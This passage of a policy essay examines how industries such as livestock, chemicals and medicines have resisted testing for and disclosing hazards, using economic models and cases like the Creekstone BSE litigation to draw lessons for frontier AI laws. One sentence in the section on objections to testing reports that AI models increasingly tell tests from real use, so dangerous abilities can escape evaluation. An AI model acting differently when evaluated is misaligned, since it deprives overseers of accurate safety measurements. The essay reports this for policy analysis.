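# How industries resist measuring their own hazards, how measurement becomes mandatory, and what this predicts for AI

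## What measuring a hazard involves and what the law can require

Measuring a hazard means finding out whether a product or activity can hurt people, how badly and how often. Some harms are obvious, such as the collapse of a badly designed building. But when a solvent causes cancer twenty years after exposure, somebody has to look for the effect. The company that makes the solvent can usually do this best, because it knows the ingredients and receives the complaints. It could also lose sales, pay damages or face new restrictions if it finds harm.

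Disputes over who must test for hazards and who can see the results recur throughout the modern history of product safety. Livestock producers, chemical manufacturers, drug companies and carmakers have at different times opposed rules requiring them to test for dangers or disclose them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face broadly similar laws.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, a study of the information missing from US environmental law, describes several forms that a company's advantage can take. The company may have done its own research, or it may have only hints and the expertise to interpret them. It may also not have taken a sample yet, but know where to take one and be able to do so more cheaply than an outsider. This last case matters for the design of laws because a rule that covers only what a company already knows does not apply to it.

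### Kinds of measurement

Testing before sale takes place under controlled conditions, as when a laboratory exposes rats to a chemical or engineers drive a car into a wall. It can keep a dangerous product from reaching customers. But tests are short, and they miss rare or slow effects. Prescription drugs undergo far more testing than most products, yet Wagner cites research showing that a fifth of new drugs turned out, within 25 years of use, to have serious or life-threatening effects that were unknown or undisclosed when the regulator approved them.

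Post-market surveillance collects evidence after a product is in use, to catch what earlier tests missed. Some of that evidence comes from incident reports, which each describe a single event. A hundred complaints could be alarming or trivial, depending on how many people use the product and how many injured people never reported. Drawing conclusions from the reports usually requires comparing users with non-users.

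In 1980, as Wagner recounts, the US Center for Disease Control linked a surge in cases of toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, to tampons and asked the manufacturers for their safety research. It received almost none. It then ran a second study of its own and identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks. Evidence in a later lawsuit showed that one manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had received 150 complaints of a more serious nature between 1975 and 1980, and that up to the trial it had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection.

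Monitoring emissions or exposure shows only how much of a substance leaves the factory pipe or ends up in people's blood. The figure means little without a separate test of what that dose does to the body.

Outsiders, such as universities, regulators or rival firms, can measure a hazard without the conflict of interest, but they usually have less information. In Wagner's example, cigarette companies learned that traces of ammonia could make their product more addictive, while researchers outside the industry struggled even to characterise how addictive nicotine was.

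### Four separate duties

Suppose a company sells a spray for waterproofing tents, and nobody knows yet that its vapour scars the lungs of people who use it every week for several years.

If a legislature imposed only a duty to test, the company would have to pay for an inhalation study before selling the spray. But if the rats developed scars, the company could keep the results secret and still comply with the law.

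If the company only has a duty to report, it does not have to run any studies. If a hospital doctor writes to it about three campsite workers with damaged lungs, it must pass the letter to the regulator, but without such a letter it has nothing to pass on. Oddly for a safety law, a careful competitor that had studied its own spray would have more to report.

A duty to publish might require a company to post on its website every safety study it has, but a company with no studies could comply by leaving the page empty.

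Finally, the law might require the company only to let others measure. The company would have to sell cans to university laboratories and drop any contract term that forbids buyers to test the spray. It would do no testing itself, so the scarring would be discovered only if some researcher suspected a problem and had the money to investigate.

Actual laws also separate the duty to report a hazard from the duty to test for one. US law requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical, and who obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that it poses a substantial risk, to inform the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the agency's guidance, *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, they have 30 days to do so in ordinary cases. The duty covers only information they obtain. Undark (2020), a science magazine, carried the complaint that manufacturers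 have no legal obligation to test their own chemicals for toxicity. That is slightly overstated, since Wagner lists exceptions such as pesticides and certain suspect substances, but for most chemicals there has been a duty to report without a general duty to test.

A duty to disclose hazards may also discourage firms from investigating them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that decide how much to learn about the dangers of their products. For any given level of knowledge, consumers are better off when disclosure is mandatory. But firms in the model learn more when they can withhold bad results, so requiring disclosure can leave society worse off. This argument assumes that firms can choose whether to investigate, so it is much weaker when the law also requires testing, though a firm could still choose a weak test.

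### Who holds the results

If only the company has a finding, only the company can act on it. The finding may still come out in court, because injured customers who sue can often obtain internal documents. Wagner sees this as one reason some companies prefer never to create such documents.

A regulator that receives the finding can order a recall or a warning, but the public may still not learn what was found. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household goods in the United States, generally may not reveal what a company has reported to it unless the agency has filed a legal complaint, reached a settlement, published a health finding or obtained the company's consent. The same restrictions generally prevent it from telling one firm in a supply chain that another has already reported the fault. In the meantime, shoppers do not know to avoid the product, and outsiders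 cannot judge whether the regulator responded sensibly.

Publication solves those problems but creates others, because rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can also read what is published. EPA publishes the chemical risk notices it receives in an online database, but companies may claim confidentiality for some of the contents.

American aviation has a voluntary reporting scheme in which reports go to an agency with no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, started the scheme in April 1975. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA concluded that the scheme would work better if the space agency NASA received the reports instead, and the two signed an agreement that August. NASA removes the names, publishes what it learns and does not give the FAA anything that would identify the people involved,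 unless a report concerns a crime or an accident.

### Terms used in reporting laws

An incident is an event in which a product or system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Incident Investigation*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, urges employers to investigate close calls in which a worker might have been hurt if circumstances had been slightly different. The guidance does not require this, and the Texas Department of Insurance notes that employers have no obligation to keep records of near misses.

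A reporting threshold defines which events a company must report, by their severity or kind. US law sets a daily "reportable quantity" for accidental releases of hazardous substances, and as Wagner points out, the duty to report applies when the company believes it has exceeded that quantity. The threshold for consumer goods is much lower. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if nobody has been hurt. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable normally has no more than ten working days to investigate, and the agency's staff advise companies to report when in doubt.

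A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for those who report. A pilot who breaks an aviation rule and files a report with NASA within ten days avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the pilot had committed no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA treats the filing as a sign of a constructive attitude. The term has other meanings too. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, uses it for provisions in state AI laws that treat a company as compliant if it meets a designated federal standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the protection of outside researchers who test a company's AI system.

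Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. A weak national law that preempts stronger state laws can leave less measurement in place than no national law would. States can also override city rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a statute that reserves AI regulation to the state and displaces local rules.

A gatekeeper is a private body, such as a scientific journal, an insurer or a large buyer, that can refuse to deal with anyone who does not measure their hazards. It can do this without a statute, but it may have its own reasons to avoid measurement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability, and that after an incident they may bury investigators' findings to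 avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says this already happens in cyber insurance.

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after release. Evaluators might test whether a model can break into a practice computer network, or whether it will ignore an instruction when that is the only way to finish a task. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. State laws define these companies by the computing power they use in training. The first such statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

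### Respectable reasons to object

The most obvious objection to requiring tests is their cost. Wagner quotes an estimate of $231 million for testing a single drug in the early 1990s. Wagner also quotes another legal scholar, Richard Pierce, who worries that no finite amount of testing could reveal everything there is to learn about a substance. A company that pays for research and publishes it also benefits competitors who paid nothing. US pesticide law addresses this by making competitors share the cost of required studies that are relevant to their own products.

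Most screening tests produce some false alarms by design, because they are meant to miss few real dangers. A bad result hurts a manufacturer more than a clean one helps. A clean result shows only that the substance did not cause a few particular harms in one setting, such as cancer in rats that ate it. A bad result does lasting damage to the substance's reputation, even when nobody knows how well the result applies to humans.

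Some tests are poor or measure the wrong thing, an objection that seems especially strong for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares the field with clinical trials and civil aviation, and concedes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Requiring a flawed test might create considerable expense and give false reassurance.

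Trade secrets can be a real concern, since a rival may learn from a full safety file how to copy the product. California's AI statute, in the AGORA copy, partly accommodates this concern. It lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes if the developer describes and justifies the redactions, as far as secrecy permits, and keeps the unredacted version for five years. Wagner accepts that trade secrets explain some of industry's resistance to disclosure laws, but not all.

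Companies also have grounds to fear what a jury will make of preliminary data. Merrell Dow lost early lawsuits over birth defects blamed on Bendectin, its drug for morning sickness, and later evidence put the chance that the drug had caused any at somewhere between low and zero. But the case is a weaker argument for staying silent about hazards than it appears, because Merrell Dow had run only a few safety studies, all after the drug went on sale, and Wagner attributes the early liability to that lack of testing.

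Resistance to measurement is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a company has something to hide. Lin, a legal scholar, describes the chemical industry's failure to test as a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation, and a firm can respond that way without knowing of any harm. In AI, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) found that developers report least where bad findings could damage their reputation or attract regulation, which looks like evasion. But one interviewee said that meaningful evaluations do not exist for most kinds of social impact, so developers may be both evading scrutiny and lacking good tests. Showing concealment requires evidence of what a company knew and when. Such evidence sometimes surfaces. A Kansas court found that A.H. Robins, maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, had commissioned studies and then dropped or concealed them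 when the results were unfavourable.

The four older industries differ in which measurement companies or officials blocked, and in what the law eventually required.

| Industry | Hazard | Blocked measurement | Eventual mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock and meat | Animal infections that can reach people | Tests on herds and carcasses | Government orders to test for particular diseases and bacteria |
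| Industrial chemicals | Slow or hidden toxicity | Toxicity tests on chemicals already on sale | EU data requirements (2006); wider US powers to order tests (2016) |
| Medicines | Side effects and drugs that do not work | Publication of unfavourable trials | US law requiring companies to register many trials and post results (2007) |
| Cars | Defects that cause crashes and fires | Reports of early warning signs to the regulator | US law requiring regular data on claims and complaints (2000) |

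## Why a company can gain by not testing

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that companies will often reveal their products' faults even when no law requires it. This process, called unraveling, depends on buyers knowing that a company has test results, so it may fail when the company can choose not to test.

### Unraveling

Suppose five companies sell similar heaters, and each has tested its own for fire risk. Allowing for that risk, the heaters are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer. Buyers know that all five companies have results but have seen none of them. If every company kept quiet, buyers would pay the average value, 60. The companies with the two best heaters would therefore publish their results and charge more. The three remaining heaters are worth 40 on average, so the company whose heater is worth 60 would publish as well.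 The last two are worth 30 on average, so the company whose heater is worth 40 would also publish. Only the maker of the worst heater would stay silent, and buyers could infer from its silence that its heater is the worst.

Several things can interrupt this. Publishing may be expensive. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) attribute a substantial part of the cost of certifying a new drug to disclosing its quality rather than learning it. Buyers may disbelieve the company, fail to notice that a result is missing, or not care because the harm falls on somebody else.

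Another obstacle, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985, is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose a solvent is worth 100 to a buyer if it is safe and 20 if it is hazardous, and one in five is hazardous. Buyers will pay 84 for a solvent that they know nobody has tested (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20). Now suppose half of the companies selling these solvents have tested them, but buyers do not know which half. Companies with clean results publish them. Of every 100 companies, 60 stay silent. Fifty of these never tested, and their solvents are worth 84 on average. The other 10 have bad results, and their solvents are worth 20. Buyers will pay the average for the silent group, about 73, so a company that knows its solvent is hazardous can sell it for 73 instead of 20.

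The companies that never tested lose about 11 each and want to prove that they are not hiding anything. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they cannot, because a private auditor cannot find out whether a company has information about a risk. The state is more likely to find out, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

### When the company chooses whether to test

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) treats testing itself as a choice and assumes that tests are free. A small fee makes the paper's result easier to see, so suppose a company can test its solvent privately at a cost of 2.

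If companies may withhold results, a market in which nobody tests is unstable. In such a market, a solvent with no published result sells for 84. A company that tests in secret has an 80% chance of a good result, which it publishes to get 100. Otherwise it publishes nothing and still gets 84. That averages 96.8, or 94.8 after the testing fee of 2, so every company has a reason to test. Once buyers realise this, they treat the lack of a published result as a sign of hazard and pay only 20. Every company then tests and nets 82 on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 2). That is less than the 84 each would have earned if testing had been impossible, but a company that skipped the test would get only 20.

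Suppose instead that the law requires companies to publish any test results they have but does not require them to test. If companies obey, buyers know that a company with no published results has not tested, so its solvent sells for 84 again. A company that tests still nets 82, so no company tests. Buyers then have less information than they had before the law, which was meant to inform them.

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find a related effect in a model of companies and investors. When companies risk being sued for hiding bad news, they volunteer less good news. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

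The solvent example also exaggerates the problem, because the company in it cannot act on a bad result. Suppose each unit costs 50 to make and the company can test before starting production. It would abandon a solvent that it could sell for only 20. The company would then earn 38 on average if it tested (0.8 × 50 − 2) and 34 if it sold the solvent untested, so it would test even though it had to publish the result.

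In Polinsky and Shavell's more general model, firms that learn about a hazard can adjust their prices, so those with cheap tests still run them under mandatory disclosure, though too few of them. When demand is linear, information about a hazard is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so the firm will refuse some tests that would be worth their cost to society. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when mandatory disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure.

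Voluntary disclosure encourages testing only if buyers are suspicious enough of companies that disclose nothing. In the example, a secret test pays for itself when a solvent with no disclosed results sells for less than 97.5. Buyers who thought the chance of a hazard was 3%, when it was really 20%, would pay slightly more than that, and no company would bother to test. Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that consumers seem to assume most products are safe, whether or not anybody has done expensive research. Customers are also unlikely to connect an illness that appears decades after exposure with the manufacturer.

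### When other people bear the harm

Now suppose that factories buy the solvent to clean metal, and that its fumes can harm people who live nearby. It cleans equally well whether or not it is toxic, so the factories pay 100 either way. If it is toxic, it does 80 worth of damage to the neighbours. The company earns 100 if it does not test and 98 if it does. Unraveling cannot help, because the buyers have no reason to pay less for a solvent that has no disclosed test results. A duty to disclose does not discourage testing here, because the company would not test even without that duty.

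A test would still be worth doing. If the company knew that its solvent was toxic, it could change the formula for 10. Testing, and changing the formula when necessary, would cost 4 on average (2 for the test, plus a one-in-five chance of spending 10). Doing nothing would cost the neighbours 16 on average. Whether the company tests depends on what the law makes it pay for.

| What the company must pay for | Earnings without a test | Earnings with a test |
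|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 98 |
| All harm | 84 | 96 |
| Only harm from hazards it knew about | 100 | 96 |

Lawyers call the rule in the second row strict liability. The company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it tests to avoid causing it. Under the third rule, the company earns the same as under strict liability if it tests, but it pays nothing for the harm if it doesn't, so it earns more by not testing.

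Shavell (1992) worked out the general case in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if they were careless, the outcome depends on details such as whether courts count a failure to investigate as carelessness.

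Most businesses insure themselves against lawsuits, which complicates the decision to investigate a risk. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, someone who has not investigated pays a premium based on average damages. Someone who investigates may turn out to belong to a dangerous class and have to pay more. Information helps people choose sensible precautions, but seeking it makes their future costs uncertain. If they dislike that uncertainty enough, they may prefer not to know, even when the information is free.

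### How toxic-injury law rewards ignorance

Wagner argues that American law on toxic products has in practice protected manufacturers who do not test, although on paper it has often looked closer to the second row of the table than to the third. The injured person has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. In Wagner's survey of the case law, all courts required some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in doing this research because the manufacturer often has a legal right to keep the product's composition secret.

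In the solvent example, suppose the neighbours have a one-in-ten chance of proving their case without a study from the company. A company that doesn't test then expects to pay 1.6 instead of 16, and earns 98.4. A company that tests earns 96, as before. Testing is better only if the neighbours' chance of winning without the company's study is above one in four. Wagner criticises Shavell for assuming that injured people can get their evidence elsewhere.

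Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research matched the best scientific knowledge of its day if the hazard was discovered only later. But other courts reject this defence, and injured people can usually choose where to sue. A manufacturer also cannot know in advance how much research will satisfy a court. If it does slightly too little, it loses the defence, and plaintiffs can use any bad results against it.

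This argument is strongest for common illnesses with many possible causes, such as most cancers. If a product injures people immediately, or causes a rare disease with almost no other cause, victims can link the harm to the product without the manufacturer's help, so not testing protects the company much less.

### The company that tests alone

Competition makes the problem worse. Two rival solvents with similar chemistry might both sell for 84 to buyers who care about the hazard, under a law that makes companies publish whatever they find. If only one company tests, it has a one-in-five chance of seeing its price fall to 20 while its rival still sells at 84. The rival's solvent may be just as toxic, but no study has shown it. If the two solvents are identical and the result is clean, both companies can charge 100, but only one has paid for the test.

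Wagner cites figures from the mid-1990s of $2 million to $4 million for testing whether a single chemical causes cancer. A company that reports a bad result may also face demands for further tests, or lengthy proceedings over whether it can keep selling the product without restrictions. A competitor that has avoided investigating has nothing to report and will probably escape both.

A rule that binds every company at once removes much of this disadvantage, so careful companies have a reason to support one. They may also have less admirable reasons. According to a history that Wagner cites, some drug manufacturers welcomed the creation of the Food and Drug Administration because it drove out small producers.

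### Evidence on what companies do

The best-known evidence on unraveling comes from a study of salad dressing that Alan Mathios published in 2000. It compared the American market before and after a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but many of the fattier ones did not, and the fattiest lost market share once the law applied. Unraveling had therefore been only partial, even though fat costs little to measure and matters to consumers. The study provides little evidence about whether disclosure laws discourage testing, because manufacturers could easily find out a dressing's fat content.

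Evidence on testing is more indirect. Wagner wrote in 1997 that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect research into slow-acting harms. The most useful figures come from a 1984 report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, which compared how much scientists knew about different classes of chemical. They could make at least a partial assessment of the health risks for 34% of pesticides and their ingredients and 36% of drugs and their ingredients, two classes that generally needed testing before sale. For other chemicals in commerce the figure was between 10% and 12%. (Wagner's text gives 94% for pesticides and 92% for drugs, but those percentages appear to leave out every substance that lacked even minimal data.)

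This comparison cannot show that the law made the difference, because drugs and pesticides are meant to affect living things, and their manufacturers might have tested them more anyway. But the council also found no toxicity data for 78% of the unregulated chemicals produced at a rate of at least a million pounds a year, and none for 76% of those produced in smaller quantities. If companies had chosen what to test by how many people might be exposed, they should have tested more of the high-volume chemicals.

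American law also required companies to submit any safety results they had when they notified the government of a new chemical. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term effects. One would expect roughly this result when companies must report test results but have no general duty to test, although some of the chemicals may have seemed too harmless to justify the expense of testing.

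Some companies do test willingly. Levin and colleagues note that firms in several unregulated industries pay to disclose the quality of their products, presumably because their customers notice. George Eads and Peter Reuter, who studied nine companies in the early 1980s, concluded that how much safety research a company did depended most on senior management's commitment. One case study of the chemical company Monsanto described careful attention to safety during product development, though Eads and Reuter had doubts about that research.

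Their interviews also suggest that many failures to test involve no calculation. Different departments handled different stages of a design, and officials could wrongly assume that someone else had checked for hazards. Managers had reasons to get a product to market quickly and could expect to change jobs before any slow-acting harm appeared. A legal duty to test might help in such companies simply by making someone responsible for testing.

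### Pairing a duty to report with a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose the results. In the first example with a solvent company, a company that must both test and disclose nets 82 and can no longer earn 84 by not testing. A government that requires disclosure therefore needs to require testing too.

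A duty to test might be enough by itself in a market with attentive buyers. They would know that every company had a result, so unraveling could lead companies to disclose their results. The duty would not be enough where the harm falls on third parties, or where a company can run several tests and publish only the flattering ones, as drug companies have done with clinical trials.

Courts could impose something close to a duty to test without a new statute. Wagner proposes that courts presume a product caused the injury if its manufacturer has not done a minimum of testing, and protect manufacturers whose testing was comprehensive. In the table, such a presumption would lower the earnings of a company that does not test from 100 back towards 84. Wagner (2022) again argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should make companies investigate what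 they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

Under either version, somebody must decide which tests count. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a higher standard can give buyers better information. Regulators who write the standard can leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that require no test of how long the brake cables last. Wagner's suggested minimum for chemicals is a cheap laboratory test on bacteria. It would be a large improvement on no data, but by the estimates Wagner cites, it may miss more than half of the substances that cause cancer in rodents.

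## Livestock and meat: refusing access to the test

Sometimes a test exists and someone wants to run it but needs permission to buy the kit or take the sample. In American agriculture, both officials and producers have refused that permission.

### Creekstone and the 1913 serum law

In December 2003, officials found mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) in a cow in Washington State. BSE destroys the brains of cattle, and people who eat infected beef can develop a similar fatal illness. About 190 people had died of it by 2006, almost all in Britain. Japan, South Korea and other countries banned American beef, and exports fell by 75%, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2007).

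Creekstone Farms, a Kansas company that slaughtered about 300,000 cattle a year, had been sending 15% to 20% of its meat to Japan. CIDRAP News' *USDA won't let firm test its cattle for BSE* (2004) reported that Japan tested all its own cattle and wanted the United States to do the same. Creekstone decided to test every animal it slaughtered. It built a laboratory and sent employees to France, where the test manufacturer Bio-Rad trained them. But Bio-Rad could not sell it the kits without permission from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

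In March 2004 the department restricted BSE kits to laboratories it had approved, and in April it turned Creekstone down. A USDA official then suggested that Creekstone work as a satellite of Kansas State University's authorised testing programme. Creekstone asked to do so, and the department refused again, saying that BSE testing was "an inherently governmental function".

The department relied on the Virus-Serum-Toxin Act of 1913. The D.C. Circuit's *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008) recounts that Congress passed the Act after reports that farmers were buying ineffective serum against hog cholera. The Act bans "worthless, contaminated, dangerous, or harmful" viruses, serums, toxins and "analogous" products intended for treating domestic animals. To use it against Creekstone, the department had to argue that a test kit was analogous to a serum and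 that testing a dead cow's brain was a form of treatment. Its own regulations supported the second argument by defining treatment to include diagnosis.

In 2007 Judge James Robertson ruled for Creekstone. He accepted that the department could regulate diagnostic tests in general, but not a test that works only on dead animals and detects an incurable disease. The department had also argued that the kits were essentially worthless for the healthy young cattle Creekstone wanted to test, and Robertson noted that a kit could not be both worthless and used for treatment.

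The appeals court reversed this in August 2008 by two votes to one. Judge Karen Henderson conceded in her opinion that the kit was plainly not worthless or harmful. She found the department's authority in a general phrase, added to the Act in 1985, that allows rules needed "otherwise to carry out" the law. She also accepted that BSE testing is diagnosis and helps officials trace and manage the disease. Judge Judith Rogers agreed with the outcome, but on the narrower ground that the department could attach conditions to import permits. Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented because he saw no resemblance between test kits and serums.

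Creekstone had also claimed that the refusal was arbitrary, but neither court had considered that claim when the appeals court sent the case back. The 2008 ruling therefore established that the department could forbid private testing, but did not settle whether it had good reason to.

### What the larger producers feared

The National Cattlemen's Beef Association opposed Creekstone's plan. Its chief economist, Gregg Doud, put the cost of testing at $30 or more per animal, according to eFeedLink's *US Cattle Producers Face Substantial Costs If 100% Mad Cow Testing Adopted* (2004). At that price, testing would have cost Creekstone about $9 million a year, which it was willing to pay because it claimed to be losing $200,000 a day in revenue. But Doud predicted that if one company exported tested beef, testing would become the standard in every export market and probably at home. The United States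 slaughters more than 30 million cattle a year, so testing them all would have cost roughly $1 billion.

Doud also worried that a false positive could become public and disrupt cattle prices. Miller (2004) reported in *NCBA, BEEF PRODUCERS OBJECT TO PRIVATE BSE TESTS* that other producers thought private testing would weaken the government's position in trade talks with Japan.

According to McEowen's legal case note, *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*, the big meatpackers objected in public that the test would give false reassurance, while in private they complained to the department that it would give Creekstone a marketing advantage. The note cites no document for the private complaints, but the commercial motive was publicly known. The Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with USDA on mad cow* reported that the larger companies feared they would have to run the same expensive tests if Creekstone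 advertised its own.

The producers feared unraveling, and the ban prevented it. They could oppose testing without believing that their cattle were infected. If the test had no safety value, universal testing would have raised costs for all of them and given none an advantage over the others.

### The argument about young cattle

The department's scientific case was strong. BSE symptoms take two to eight years to appear, five on average, and the rapid test detects the abnormal protein only in the two or three months before they do. Most American cattle are slaughtered before the age of two, so an infected animal would almost certainly test negative. One beef executive quoted by Miller compared the plan to testing schoolchildren for Alzheimer's disease.

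European data support the department on this point. The European Commission's *Report on the Monitoring and Testing of Ruminants* (2004) estimated that 6% of the healthy slaughtered cattle tested in 2003, about half a million animals, were under two years old. None of them tested positive. From 2001 to 2003, EU countries tested more than 30 million cattle and found only two cases in animals younger than 30 months. The tests would have missed young cattle in the early stages of the disease, so the number infected is unknown. The same weakness made Creekstone's plan a poor safety measure.

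It doesn't follow that the government should have forbidden the plan. Creekstone offered to pay for the tests and destroy any carcass that failed. The department's main objection was that Creekstone's marketing would have implied "a consumer safety aspect that is not scientifically warranted". A rule limiting the claims on the label might have dealt with that. Robertson thought such questions belonged with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. Sentelle read the record as showing that Creekstone only wanted to assure foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as their own.

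The department itself tested more than 750,000 cattle over 26 months from June 2004, concentrating on older and visibly sick animals, and found two more cases. It then cut the programme to about 40,000 animals a year. The programme was a sensible way to estimate how common the disease was, but the government remained the only body able to test for it.

### Compulsory testing in Europe

Between 1990 and 2001, the only BSE surveillance that EU law required was for farmers and vets to report sick animals, according to Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) in *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*. In November 2000, agriculture ministers rejected a mass testing programme that the European Commission and France supported, according to CORDIS's *Mass testing for BSE rejected by Council of Ministers*. They chose to test high-risk cattle over 30 months old first.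 That month, a test on a slaughtered cow revealed Germany's first home-grown case. The Independent's *Germany confirms its first BSE case* called it a blow to longstanding German claims that the country's own cattle were free of the disease.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1248/2001* (2001) required most member states, from July 2001, to test every animal over 30 months old slaughtered for food. The carcass could not normally receive its health mark until the result came back negative. FWi's *EU tests show no hidden BSE* (2001) reported only 76 positives among 1.7 million healthy cattle in the first four months of that year.

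The programme also showed how much the old system had missed. In 2003 the EU's 15 member states found 1,364 infected cattle, and a farmer or vet had reported only 22% of them as suspect. Nielsen and colleagues found that in the ten years to 2026, none of the EU's cases had been reported as suspect before testing.

The success of the European requirement shows that a duty to report sick animals is a poor substitute for a duty to test. It does not show that Creekstone's tests would have found anything, because most American beef cattle would have been too young for the requirement to cover. As cases declined, the EU relaxed the rules. From 2013 it let 25 countries stop testing healthy slaughtered cattle, according to *The European Union summary report on surveillance* (Nonno, Ru and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the EU and Northern Ireland still tested 980,624 cattle, mostly animals that had died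 on farms or looked ill, and found three cases.

### E. coli in ground beef

Between November 1992 and February 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box caused an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. Health officials in four western states confirmed more than 500 infections, and four people died. At the time, USDA inspectors checked meat for visible faults, a method that could not detect bacteria.

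The department had not treated meat containing such bacteria as "adulterated", the legal term for food unfit to sell. In autumn 1994 Michael Taylor, who ran its inspection service, announced that it would treat ground beef containing O157:H7 as adulterated. On 17 October the service said it would test 5,000 samples from plants and shops, according to the ruling in *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy*.

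Supermarket and meat industry groups sued two weeks later to stop the programme. They claimed that testing would mislead shoppers into thinking any ground beef they bought was free of dangerous bacteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994). The department would make much the same argument against Creekstone ten years later. The argument had some merit because 5,000 samples are a tiny fraction of the country's ground beef. But officials can still learn from sampling how common contamination is, and testing gives companies a reason to prevent it. In December Judge James Nowlin refused to block the tests, and Ramey (1995) reported that the groups then dropped the suit.

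The ruling gave only the government access to the meat, so companies could still restrict testing by their customers. In 2009 Michael Moss reported in the *New York Times* that many large slaughterhouses would sell beef trimmings only to grinders who agreed not to test them for *E. coli*. A positive result from a customer could have led investigators back to the slaughterhouse and forced it to recall meat it had sold to others.

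The USDA Economic Research Service credits fast food and grocery chains such as McDonald's, Burger King and Kroger, rather than meat sellers, with taking the lead in assuring meat safety. These chains had brands to protect, and they bought enough beef to insist on safer meat from their suppliers.

In 1996 the department issued a rule requiring slaughterhouses to test their own carcasses regularly for ordinary *E. coli*, a harmless relative of O157:H7 whose presence indicates faecal contamination. All plants also had to write plans for controlling hazards at each stage of production. The department would test raw meat for *Salmonella* and could withdraw its inspectors, which plants needed to operate legally, from any plant that failed repeatedly.

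### Salmonella results without consequences

A Texas company, Supreme Beef Processors, challenged the last part of that rule. A ground beef plant failed the *Salmonella* standard if more than 5 of 53 samples were positive. Supreme Beef failed three rounds of testing in 1998 and 1999, and nearly half its samples were positive in the first round. The company sued when the department moved to withdraw its inspectors.

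In December 2001 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for Supreme Beef. The statute allowed the department to act against insanitary conditions inside a plant, but the court reasoned that a failed test did not prove the plant was dirty, because the *Salmonella* might already have been in the meat when it arrived. Courts had also long held that *Salmonella* does not make raw meat adulterated, because normal cooking kills it. Nowlin had treated O157:H7 differently because many Americans consider a hamburger properly cooked when it is still pink.

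The company's complaint had some merit, since a grinding plant has no step that kills bacteria. But the company could have bought from cleaner suppliers, and the standard gave it a reason to do so. After the ruling, the department could continue sampling but could not close a plant just for failing to meet the standard.

In August 2024 the department proposed a stricter rule under which raw chicken and turkey products would count as adulterated if they contained at least ten *Salmonella* bacteria per gram and any of the strains most dangerous to people. Poultry companies objected to the cost and disputed the science behind the limit. The department withdrew the proposal in April 2025, citing the roughly 7,000 comments it had received.

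### Bird flu in milk

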